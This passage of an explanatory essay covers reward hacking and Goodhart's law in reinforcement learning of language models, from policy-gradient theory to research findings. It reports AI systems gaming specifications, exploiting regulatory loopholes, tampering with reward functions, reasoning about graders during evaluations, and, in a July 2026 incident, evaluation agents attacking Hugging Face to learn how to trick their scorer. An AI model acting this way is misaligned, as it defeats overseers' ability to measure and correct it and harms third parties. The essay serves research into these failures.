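| 1 | 0.37 | 40% | 44% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 27% | 73% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 1% | 99% | 0% |

Each row is the exact solution to a separate problem. The experiments used value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly to a fully known environment until the values converge. Increasing λ therefore moves from one regularised optimum to the next. A training run instead updates one policy step by step and may never come near any of these optima. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow roughly the steepest path, but these experiments don't test that.

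Across 30,400 data points, the true reward dropped below an earlier peak in 19.3 per cent of experiments, so drops don't require a specially designed environment. The percentage depends on how the researchers sampled environments and rewards, and therefore doesn't estimate how often proxies chosen by engineers fail.

### Stopping before the turn

The geometry also suggests when to stop. Suppose the designers don't know the true reward but do know that its angle to the proxy is at most θ. A step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction is certain not to lower the true reward only if φ + θ is at most 90 degrees. This is the same as requiring cos φ ≥ sin θ. Since cos φ determines how much proxy reward the step gains per unit of distance, the rule is to stop when

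(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's reward vector)

In the triangle, with θ = 65 degrees, the right-hand side is about 0.71. The gain per unit of distance is 0.78 on the first stretch and only 0.07 on the second, so the rule stops at the edge, where the general program is at its peak of 47 per cent.

In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, early stopping prevented every drop in true reward, but it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule is pessimistic because it stops as soon as the reward would fall under any reward function within the angle θ, even if the true reward would have kept rising. It suits tasks where a drop would be very harmful.

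The rule also depends on knowing θ. If the real angle is larger than assumed, the policy can end up as bad as it would without early stopping. Laidlaw and Liu's correlation r has the same problem, since a correlation is the cosine of an angle, with each state and action weighted by how often the reference policy visits it. Because the true reward is unknown, both approaches assume a limit on how far it can be from the proxy.

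*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a related case for limiting the optimiser. Unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises it does worse than a policy chosen without any such information. If the agent's capabilities are suitably limited, the same kind of proxy leads to an improvement, a result the paper calls "Goldilocks' Law".

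Turner, the critic of convergence theorems, called the geometric account a "really cool insight" for the theory of decision processes. He said that theorists had largely overlooked this way of looking at policies, which he had used in his own proofs. He conceded that results for exactly optimal policies are hard to obtain even in theory. The best bound he knew on the loss from optimising a wrong reward is 2/(1 − γ) times the largest reward error in any state. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 in a single state allows a loss of 20, compared with a return of 100 for earning a reward of 1 at every step. He thought a theory that doesn't assume full optimisation might do better.

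He disputed what the account implies about the systems people care about. He argued that choosing reward functions at random is an "extremely dubious" assumption, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, which makes large disagreements typical. This objection applies less to the experiments than to the general account, since the blended proxies include many at small angles, but it is a good reason not to generalise the figure of 19.3 per cent.

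His other, more serious objection is that reinforcement learning of a language model is probably very unlike value iteration or moving straight uphill through the polytope, so the paper can't directly show that such training produces the same rise and fall. The softmax rule supports this objection because it favours programs that are already common, whereas the steepest path through the polytope doesn't depend on how common each program is.

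## Goodhart's law under real policy updates

The softmax rule multiplies each output's advantage by its probability, so the output with the highest proxy reward can have almost no influence on training if the model rarely writes it. What a model learns therefore depends on both the proxy reward and what the model already writes.

### One proxy, two starting points

Suppose a model has three possible outputs for a request. A good output earns 0.8 from the proxy, an exploit that does nothing useful earns 1.0, and an ordinary output earns 0.3. The exploit is the proxy's optimum, but at the start the model writes it only once in a million attempts. The average reward is 0.40, and one averaged step with η = 1 makes these changes:

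| Output | Proxy reward | Starting probability | Advantage | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8 | 20% | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Exploit | 1.0 | 0.0001% | 0.60 | 0.0000006 |
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 80% | −0.10 | −0.08 |

The good output's logit grows more than 100,000 times as fast as the exploit's. After 115 steps, the good output's probability is about 99 per cent and the exploit's has fallen to about one in four million. The convergence theorem for the softmax rule still holds, so training would eventually reach the exploit, but here that would take hundreds of billions of steps.

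Now suppose the model starts by writing the exploit 5 per cent of the time, the good output 20 per cent and the ordinary output 75 per cent. The average reward is 0.435, so the good output's logit grows by 0.073 in the first step and the exploit's by 0.028. The good output's probability peaks at about 85 per cent after 35 steps. By then the ordinary output has nearly disappeared and the average reward is close to 0.8, which leaves the good output with almost no advantage. The exploit, at 10 per cent, still has an advantage of 0.2, so it overtakes the good output after about 80 steps and passes 90 per cent before step 120.

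Both runs use the same proxy and have the same optimum. An engineer who stopped either run after 35 steps would see a model that mostly writes good outputs.

### Selection and other update rules

Best-of-n selection optimizes a proxy without training the model. It draws n outputs from the original model and returns the one with the highest score. With the first starting policy, twenty draws have a 99 per cent chance of including the good output. The chance of including the exploit is only 0.1 per cent with a thousand draws but about 63 per cent with a million, and selection returns the exploit whenever it is drawn.

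Sampling the exploit once has a much smaller effect in training than in selection, because a policy-gradient update starts from the exploit's current probability, whereas selection doesn't depend on how rare an output was once it has been sampled. With η = 1, a single sample under the first policy would raise the exploit's probability from 1 in a million to about 2.7 in a million.

The update rule matters as much as the starting policy. Under natural policy gradient with exact averages and η = 1, the exploit's probability relative to the good output's grows by a factor of e^0.2, about 1.22, at every step, however rare the exploit is. An exploit that starts with a probability of one in a million overtakes the good output after 62 steps. A real run gets rewards only for the outputs it samples, so it could not follow this rule exactly. Still, an argument that a rare exploit is safe under one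 algorithm does not establish its safety under another.

### Which reward errors matter

Shang and colleagues prove theorems that formalize this kind of reasoning. Their setting has one request, a finite set of outputs and a policy whose logits are linear functions of each output's features. Training follows gradient flow, which is the limit of policy gradient with exact averages as the step size approaches zero. They acknowledge that this leaves out neural networks, sampling noise and interactions between different requests.

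If the proxy scores an output below the starting policy's average, that output always has a negative advantage and pushes its own logit down, because the average proxy reward never falls under gradient flow. In the three-output example, it therefore makes little difference whether the proxy gives a useless output 0.1 or 0.35, since both are below the starting average of 0.40. The exception is an output that shares many features with high-scoring ones, which can pull its logit up. A scoring error also matters if the output is actually one of the best, because training then steers away from it.

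A separate proposition covers rare outputs. Let Z be the set of outputs on which the proxy and the true reward disagree, Δ the largest disagreement, and B the length of the longest feature vector. Compare two training runs from the same start, one on the proxy and one on the true reward. Up to time T, the probabilities that they give to any set of outputs differ by at most ε if

π₀(Z) ≤ 2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T))

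where π₀(Z) is the starting policy's total probability for Z. Sampling is not the reason, because the gradients here are exact. The factor of probability in the softmax rule is enough to make the errors harmless for a time.

The guarantee weakens very quickly as T grows. In the first example, suppose the exploit's true reward is 0, so that Δ = 1, and take B = 1 and ε = 0.01. The condition then holds only up to T ≈ 1, which is a single averaged step with η = 1. A guarantee up to T = 10 would require a starting probability below 10^−45. The bound is very loose here, because the exploit stays negligible for far longer than the theorem guarantees. The theorem rules out a fast takeover by an extremely rare exploit but guarantees almost nothing about long runs.

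### Stalling at mediocre outputs

The main theorem of Shang and colleagues concerns a best output, a mediocre one and some bad ones, whose features don't overlap. If the mediocre output starts out much more common than the best, training on the true reward first concentrates on the mediocre one and reaches a long plateau, like the one Huang and colleagues describe. If the reward instead wrongly scores the mediocre output as low as the bad ones, training moves directly to the best output.

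Suppose the best, mediocre and bad outputs have true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, and probabilities of 2, 88 and 10 per cent. One step on the true reward with η = 1 lowers the best output's probability to 1.8 per cent. If a proxy differs from the true reward only by scoring the mediocre output at −1, one step on the proxy with the same η raises that probability from 2 to 2.1 per cent.

If the best output starts with probability p, the theorem shows that training on the true reward takes at least on the order of p^(−14/13) units of time to get close to the best reward, while training on the erroneous proxy takes at most on the order of p^(−1). Making the best output ten times rarer multiplies the first bound by about 12 and the second by 10. The exponents are close, but the gap between the bounds still grows without limit as p shrinks. In simulations with the same three reward values, the policy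 stalled on the mediocre output when that output scored 0.8 but not when it scored −1.

Low reward variance is known to slow policy gradients, but low variance at the start of training doesn't explain this result, because the starting variance is higher under the true reward, which trains more slowly. The variance collapses later, when the policy has concentrated on the mediocre output.

The theorem also applies when the output that scores highest on the proxy is an exploit, so the mechanism that delays a model in finding the best solution can no less delay it in finding that exploit. In the three-output example, the good output gets a mediocre proxy score, and the policy stalls there.

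Putting these results together gives five classes of reward error:

| Error in the proxy | Condition | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| High score for a poor output | It scores above the truly best output | Harmful: maximising the proxy can ruin true performance |
| Middling score for a poor output | It is more common than the best output | Harmful: training can stall near it |
| Wrong score below the starting average | The output isn't one of the best | Benign |
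| Wrong score for a rare output | Training is short enough | Benign |
| Low score for a mediocre output | It is more common than the best output | Beneficial: training avoids stalling |

Overlapping features can change these conclusions. If the features of the mediocre and best outputs point in opposing directions, rewarding the mediocre output also makes the best one less likely, and training may never reach it. If the features are very similar, training may need to reward the mediocre output to reach the best one.

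### Testing the categories on language models

Shang and colleagues tested whether the categories help to choose a reward model. The usual measure is ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred reply highest. Their variant doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every dispreferred reply scores below the average for the language model's replies, since training shouldn't make any of them more likely.

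They trained four small language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, using 13 reward models each and three runs per pairing. Another reward model stood in for the true reward. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable replies did not consistently help. The result supports the idea that some errors do more harm than others, but the theory is far from able to predict which reward model will train the best policy.

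In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether to give partial credit for partly correct answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to write replies that satisfied two constraints, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 only when the reply satisfied both. If the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one with partial credit, while it could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the starting rates were similar, both rewards tended to work.

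In some cases with very unequal starting rates, however, the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit, and the all-or-nothing reward failed. Shang and colleagues also cite work in which starting with partial credit and switching later did better when the model initially produced almost no fully correct answers.

### When a benign error turns harmful

Whether an error on a rare output is harmless depends on the starting policy, the algorithm and the length of training. Longer training is the most obvious risk, because every improvement elsewhere raises the average reward and leaves fewer outputs with a positive advantage. In the example with a 5 per cent exploit, the change happened around step 35, after the good output had lost most of its advantage.

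Wider exploration also makes rare outputs matter sooner, both the good solutions engineers hope the model will find and the exploits. For instance, if we treat the whole output as one action, sampling at a temperature of 2 replaces each output's probability with its square root, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This would take the exploit from one in a million to about one in 1,300.

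Rare exploits can also reinforce one another if they share features. Fifty thousand exploits, each with a probability of one in a million, have a combined probability of 5 per cent. Each grows at its own negligible rate if they have no features in common, but if their features are identical, a reward for any one of them raises the logits of them all. Those logits then grow by 0.028 per step, the same rate as for the single exploit at 5 per cent. Someone who measures only how often a model writes one particular cheating program may therefore greatly underestimate how readily the model could learn to cheat.

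Finally, the base model may already have learned the exploit, since its training text includes descriptions of cheating as well as of honest work. A hint in a prompt or a few examples in earlier fine-tuning could then raise the exploit's probability from one in a million to several per cent. In the three-output example, that increase cuts the number of steps before the exploit takes over from hundreds of billions to about 80.

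Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, studied an exploit that the model could easily find from the start of training. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded only citations, legal jargon and length. Ordinary answers already vary in length, so a group of eight samples usually contains some longer ones, which training can reward immediately.

Over 476 updates, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50 per cent, the level of guessing, to 7.2 per cent. Accuracy fell mostly because many more responses never reached a verdict. The share with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90 to 10.9 per cent. The trained model was right on 66 per cent of the roughly 35 questions it answered, compared with 56 per cent of those it answered before training, but this sample is too small to show that the model kept its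 legal ability.

Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is optimal under this proxy. But their assumptions also allow a policy to earn the same reward by writing an equally long, jargon-filled reply and then giving a verdict, so optimality alone doesn't determine whether the model will stop answering. The training setup gives a more specific explanation. Replies were limited to 256 tokens, but the proxy still rewarded length beyond that limit, and the average reply grew from 136 tokens to about 250. A verdict at the end would often have been cut off. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet distinguish this from a learned tendency to avoid committing to a verdict, but that testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle the question.

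### Over-optimisation curves

The classic measurements of Goodhart's law in language-model training come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to judge every policy would have been too expensive, so Gao et al. used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

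They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed one formula for best-of-n selection and another for reinforcement learning:

R_bon(d) = d(α − βd)

R_RL(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β how quickly proxy errors reduce it. For selection, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and returns to its starting level at e ≈ 2.7 times the peak distance.

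For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the formula can be written in terms of the number of samples, n. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples, and falls back to zero at about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it predicted the gold scores well.

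Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than selection to produce the same gain or the same harm. KL divergence therefore doesn't measure optimisation pressure on a common scale for both methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score there. The penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Laidlaw and colleagues later achieved real gains in other environments with an occupancy penalty.

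Larger policies did not over-optimise more. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. This is some evidence against a simple rule that more capable models exploit a given proxy more, though it compares only two sizes of model from 2022. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that more capable models do exploit proxies more, because a proxy compresses a complex goal into a simple score and stronger optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

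That account is compatible with the softmax rule, because an output that is rare in the evaluator's data can be common for the model. For example, a reward model fitted to short replies may misjudge long ones that the policy writes often. The improbable-output result protects against errors only when the policy rarely produces the output. The gold score in Gao's experiments fell during ordinary training runs, so the proxy errors responsible were probably in outputs that the policy could easily learn to produce.

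### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preference comparisons, with no separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold score, the formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic fit. Correcting for length changed the relation between KL divergence and quality but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

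Other results suggest that KL divergence is a weak predictor of over-optimisation even within one method. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained models of several sizes with a bonus for randomness. In the models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, KL divergence grew steadily without an immediate collapse, but the 2.8-billion model over-optimised severely at similar KL values. The outcome was also very sensitive to the learning rate, which neither of Gao and colleagues' formulas includes.

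The amount of preference data seems to limit how high true reward can rise before it declines. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. The peak grew roughly like √(log M). If it is proportional to √(log M), this 500-fold increase in comparisons raises the peak by about 40 per cent. The data fit this curve with an R² of 0.992, but log M does almost as well at 0.990, so the experiment hardly distinguishes between them. Both imply that collecting more comparisons brings quickly diminishing returns.

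### Training, selection and prompting compared

Rewriting a prompt is another way to optimise a proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares it with training and selection in an exact example with five outputs. One proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, and another overrates a worthless output that the model already writes half the time. The average true reward starts at 0.31.

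When the error is on rare outputs, the true reward under best-of-n rises to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as n grows. Under a regularised optimum, which stands in for flexible training, the true reward peaks at about 0.67 and falls to 0.40 by β = 0.05. Under a restricted family of changes that represents prompting, it ends at 0.60. When the error is on the common output, the first two methods do worse from the beginning, and the true reward under prompting falls to 0.04. A limited method is therefore safer only if it cannot exploit the error.

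Wahi's stand-in for training computes optimal policies instead of following policy updates. Under the softmax update rule, with the proxy that overrates rare outputs, the logit of the truly best output would initially grow by 0.080, compared with 0.022 and 0.0035 for the two overrated outputs. The regularised optimum at β = 0.05 therefore would not predict the early part of such a run.

Wahi also shows why distance from the starting policy can't rank methods by risk. In a smaller example, a set of policies that reaches a KL divergence of 0.28 allows a smaller proxy error than one that reaches only 0.013, because the farther policies move away from the overrated output. A short prompt edit can also have a large effect. In a production system Wahi describes, a changed prompt raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by copying the judge's vocabulary, but the system identified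 defects no more precisely than before.

These comparisons include no new training experiments. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared the methods using the same number of model outputs for each. They built 72 simulated settings in which a model proposes strategies under a set of rules and a simulator scores the results. In 32 of them, the rules come from real regulations, without the amendments that later closed known loopholes. The other 40 contain planted loopholes, half in realistic settings and half in invented worlds.

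The model had no instruction to look for loopholes. After each round, the software added a rule against every exploit that had succeeded, so the model had to find new ones. Best-of-n used its whole budget to sample from the original model. Iterative prompting showed the model the growing list of rules but never changed the model itself, and evolutionary prompting created new prompts from earlier ones. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes that each method found.

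| Method | Real regulations | Planted, realistic | Planted, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Iterative prompting | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in the real regulations, where 91 per cent of its strategies matched a known loophole, compared with 84 per cent for best-of-n. Liu and colleagues attribute this lead to the weight updates, which let the search move beyond what the original model tends to write. Reinforcement learning doesn't lead in the other two sets, and it trails best-of-n by more than eight points in the fictional one, so the results don't support a general ranking of the methods.

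The best-of-n figure is arguably more informative about Goodhart's law. The original model, with no further training, produced more than half of the loopholes in the real regulations. News reports and forums had described many of these loopholes, so the model may have read about them. The assumption that an exploit starts with a very small probability is false for the loopholes it produced, even before training begins.

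When Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five settings, scores mostly levelled off early, but the number of loopholes found continued to grow. Standard restraints had little effect in three high-stakes settings. Without them, the model found 70 per cent of the known loopholes. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.3 cut this to 57 per cent by reducing exploration, while a KL penalty and an entropy term made only a marginal difference. Another language model judged which strategies matched which loopholes, and it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 pairs. The simulator greatly simplifies how real institutions respond.

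### Specification gaming in current models

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, has measured how much gaming can distort the assessment of a frontier model. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In a June 2026 post, METR estimated that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

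METR doesn't regard these June figures as robust, and its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above about 16 hours. The higher figure is best read as a sign that counting cheats as successes makes the estimate meaningless. The 24-fold gap doesn't measure how often the model cheated, but cheating on long tasks must be common enough to raise the success rate from below one half to above it, which a one-in-a-million exploit could not do.

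The finding describes only the finished model, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning made the cheating more common. That requires a comparison with the model before reinforcement learning. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this comparison for models that work with images and text, using supervised fine-tuning as the baseline. In several settings, gamed answers were a larger share of the answers on which reinforcement learning had raised the proxy reward than of the trained model's answers overall. The gains in reward in those settings therefore came disproportionately from gaming.

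This also happens in smaller open models from more than one developer. When Liu and colleagues repeated their training on four other models from the Qwen and Gemma families, each found between 46 and 52 per cent of the loopholes in the real regulations. These rates depend heavily on the tasks, which were built to contain loopholes, so they can't be compared with METR's horizons or used to estimate how often a model games its tests in ordinary use.

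## Whether trained policies pursue the reward itself

A model can cheat on its tests without pursuing the score itself. A coding model can earn a lot of reward by writing programs that work. It can also game the specification, for example by storing the expected answers, out of a habit that training happened to strengthen. In reward optimisation, the model chooses actions because they raise the reward signal. A high pass rate is evidence that a policy earns reward, and stored answers are evidence of specification gaming, but neither establishes reward optimisation.

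Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without task completion to task completion without reward. In his example, it would take the reward for eating pizza without the pizza, rather than the pizza without the reward. A coding model would face this choice if it could either alter the testing software to report a pass for an empty file, or write a working program that broken testing software would score at 0. Training rarely offers this choice, since a working program usually passes its tests. The definition concerns only what the agent chooses, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward.

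### Turner's argument

In 2022 Turner argued against a view he thought common among people worried about advanced AI, that reinforcement learning almost by definition produces agents that want reward. Such an agent might eventually wirehead, seizing control of whatever delivers its reward instead of doing its task. Turner later made explicit that his argument concerns policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO.

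In the REINFORCE formula, the reward only scales the update. The network doesn't need to receive the reward as an input, let alone predict it. Turner therefore describes reward as strengthening the computations that led to it. Calling reward the agent's goal requires a further argument.

Many different motives can lead an agent to the same reward. Suppose an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting agents for reward then selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Turner adds that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but people don't pursue that above all else.

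Turner argued that which motive grows depends on what the network was computing when the reward arrived. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The robot's network is processing trash and bins at the time, so the update strengthens those computations. Turner saw no particular reason for an agent early in training to think about reward.

Turner also expected a capable robot that cares about trash to leave its own reward button alone, for the same reason that the agent in the raspberry example stays out of the maze. He thought reward might become a secondary aim of such agents, but not their main one.

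The softmax rule supports the point about motives that earn the same reward. In a rough model, "complete the task" and "do whatever scores" are two options with one logit each. If both always earn the same reward, training leaves their initial mixture unchanged. The model is rough because real motives would share most of their parameters.

### When the grader makes mistakes

One critic replied that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to earn more reward than a policy of trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will favour the reward-seeking policy. The critic argued that this difference shows up in ordinary training because most graders are imperfect, so the system doesn't have to discover anything as unusual as a reward button.

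The rough picture can put numbers on this reply. Suppose 5 per cent of requests come with flawed tests, which a working program fails but a program written to suit the tests passes. The task-directed option then earns 0.95 on average and the reward-directed one earns 1. With η = 1, the averaged softmax rule gives these times:

| Initial share of the reward-directed option | Requests with flawed tests | Steps until both options are equally common |
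|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | never |
| 10% | 1% | about 660 |
| 10% | 5% | about 130 |
| one in a million | 5% | about 10 million |

The critic is right that the premise of equal reward fails as soon as the grader makes errors that a policy can exploit. But this reply doesn't refute Turner's premise about what the network was already computing. Those existing computations determine the initial share, and therefore whether the change takes a hundred steps or ten million.

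The critic also challenged the premise that training only strengthens what a network already computes. If that were true, the critic argued, it would seem surprising that GPT-3, an early large language model, came to process the meaning of words and not just statistical associations between them. Turner replied that an agent rewarded for leaving mazes has to distinguish exits from walls to choose its moves, so training builds features for both, but the agent doesn't have to represent the memory location that stores its reward. He added that GPT-3's training supplies the correct output each time, which reinforcement learning does not.

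Turner's answer works for a maze where reaching the exit always brings the reward. It is weaker for a coding model graded by flawed tests, because representing what the grader checks would improve that model's score.

But a policy could earn a higher score without optimising for reward. A collection of habits, such as storing answers when the tests are few and visible, could exploit the same flawed tests and also earn an average of 1. The critic's argument is therefore a good reason to expect specification gaming, but a weaker reason to expect a policy that would abandon its task for reward in situations unlike training.

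### Learners that plan

Other critics object, as in the raspberry dispute, that Turner's argument does not cover learners that plan using predicted reward. Turner accepts that systems pursue reward if they use most of their computation to search for it explicitly, but not that this applies to AlphaZero, which judges positions with a learned evaluation.

Best-of-n selection is a clearer case, because the combined system selects the output that the reward model scores highest, even if the language model that writes the outputs does not pursue a high score. These examples limit the scope of Turner's argument but do not contradict its premises.

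Another objection is that policy-gradient training can produce a learner that responds to reward. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two arms, and the left one gives more reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to choose left. If someone then swaps the arms, it keeps choosing left until further training slowly changes its parameters. A network with a memory behaves differently if it receives a record of its past rewards and the arms sometimes swap during training. After a swap, it chooses the wrong arm a few times and then abruptly switches to the other, with no change to its parameters.

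A short calculation shows why waiting for a few failures makes sense. Suppose the better arm gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the worse arm 20 per cent, and the chance that a swap has just happened is one in a thousand. A failure is four times as likely after a swap as before it. Five failures in a row multiply the odds of a swap by 4⁵ = 1,024, which makes a swap slightly more likely than not.

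According to this objection, we can't infer how a trained policy works from how its training algorithm works. REINFORCE doesn't model the environment or search for reward, but a policy it trains may do both. The critic compares REINFORCE to evolution, which produced people who plan even though it doesn't plan itself.

But the example does not meet Turner's test, because collecting the reward is the whole task in a bandit. The critic also notes that once the problem is solved, a simple rule that switches arms after enough failures can replace the more elaborate algorithm. Policies that adapt quickly to reward can therefore rely on very different internal computations.

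Language models also learn from text written by people, who plan, so they may be somewhat able to plan for reward before reinforcement learning begins. That doesn't mean they will pursue reward. People can plan for reward too, but one commenter would refuse to leave a family for a machine that supplies perfect experiences.

### What Turner withdrew

Turner no longer endorses his earlier claim that a system won't know about reward early in its training. In 2022 he was mostly picturing a robot that learns from scratch. A language model is trained on text about rewards and reward-seeking AI before reinforcement learning begins, so it can have thoughts about reward from the start, and reinforcement learning can strengthen them. Turner still maintains that reward is not by definition an agent's goal, and that reward functions don't represent goals in realistic settings.

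In the rough picture, this could mean a much higher initial share for the reward-directed option, and so a much faster change.

Turner has two further reasons for considering reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. A model may learn from its training text that smart AIs seek reward, think of itself as a smart AI, and act accordingly. He also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

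Even so, Turner described the cheating observed in language models as almost entirely specification gaming. His evidence on tampering includes a 2024 Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged a Claude model towards modifying its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, but it was far less capable than today's models. Turner acknowledged that the count covers only tampering, and that researchers lacked a reliable test for other forms of reward optimisation.

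He has set out two falsifiable predictions. The first concerns whether a credible published result will show a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets all of these conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it picks a higher reward signal without task completion over the reverse more than 70 per cent of the time, across diverse tasks.
- The behaviour comes from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations that teach the system to maximise reward.
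- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

In the second prediction, Turner expects that such behaviour will not arise spontaneously. To count as spontaneous, the behaviour must meet every condition in the first prediction. It must also appear in a model that has never read about AI, persist after researchers remove the model's stereotypes of badly behaved AI, or be traced by a credible analysis to reinforcement learning alone.

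The condition about influencing the reward signal is stricter than Turner's definition. A model that always produced whatever the grader rewarded and ignored the user would choose reward over the task, even if it never tampered with the grader.

### Reasoning about graders

There is evidence that models think about reward more often as reinforcement learning proceeds. In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied "metagaming", which is reasoning about oversight or scoring that is not part of the task's scenario. They tracked it over part of the o3 model's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In alignment evaluations, the share of runs in which the model said it was probably in such an evaluation rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although its training included no alignment environments. Metagaming in the broader sense also rose in tests of engineering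 ability.

In Log Falsification, a scenario that pressures the model to falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The model also searched more often for a grader that it assumed was present.

The increase fits Turner's revised view that training can strengthen thoughts about reward, but it doesn't show that those thoughts determine what the model does. In a scenario about a survey on seeking power, reasoning about oversight increased while the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated and ended near where it started.

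The released version of o3 is even harder to interpret. Between the end of that training phase and release, metagaming in Log Falsification fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on a way to tell which it learned.

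Even an explicit sentence such as "to get a higher reward, I should do this" is ambiguous. Turner notes that the model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a pattern from its training text. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model whose reasoning can be interpreted in nearly any way, with several layers of what "they" would want it to think they want.

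In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases some models' misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. They think the models come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. Inoculation prompting, which reduces the gap between what developers intend and what training rewards, partly prevents this.

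When Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of that study's evaluations on their o3 checkpoints, they found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning. The two results needn't conflict, because successful reward hacking remained very rare in that part of o3's training. Wider misbehaviour after cheating also doesn't show that a model is pursuing reward, since a model that had only learned to disregard instructions might behave worse too.

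### The motive in the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR. They conclude that the agents' main motive seems to have been to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

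In a shorter summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning was to learn enough about the scorer to trick or tamper with it. Other reasons included finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining shared resources. Deceiving people only rarely seemed to be the aim.

This is hard to reconcile with Turner's earlier judgement that observed cheating was almost entirely specification gaming, because tampering with a scorer is an attempt to control the signal itself. The agents could already produce answers that would have passed, but they kept working because they wrongly thought the scorer would check whether they had got those answers legitimately. Their behaviour therefore depended on a belief about the scorer, and a simple habit of submitting anything that passes would not have led to so much effort.

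The incident still doesn't provide the choice in Turner's test, because many of the agents had impossible tasks and so could not choose to complete the task and forgo the score. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the others. This would be odd for an agent that cared only about its own score, although some of those agents thought they had already disqualified themselves and so had little to lose.

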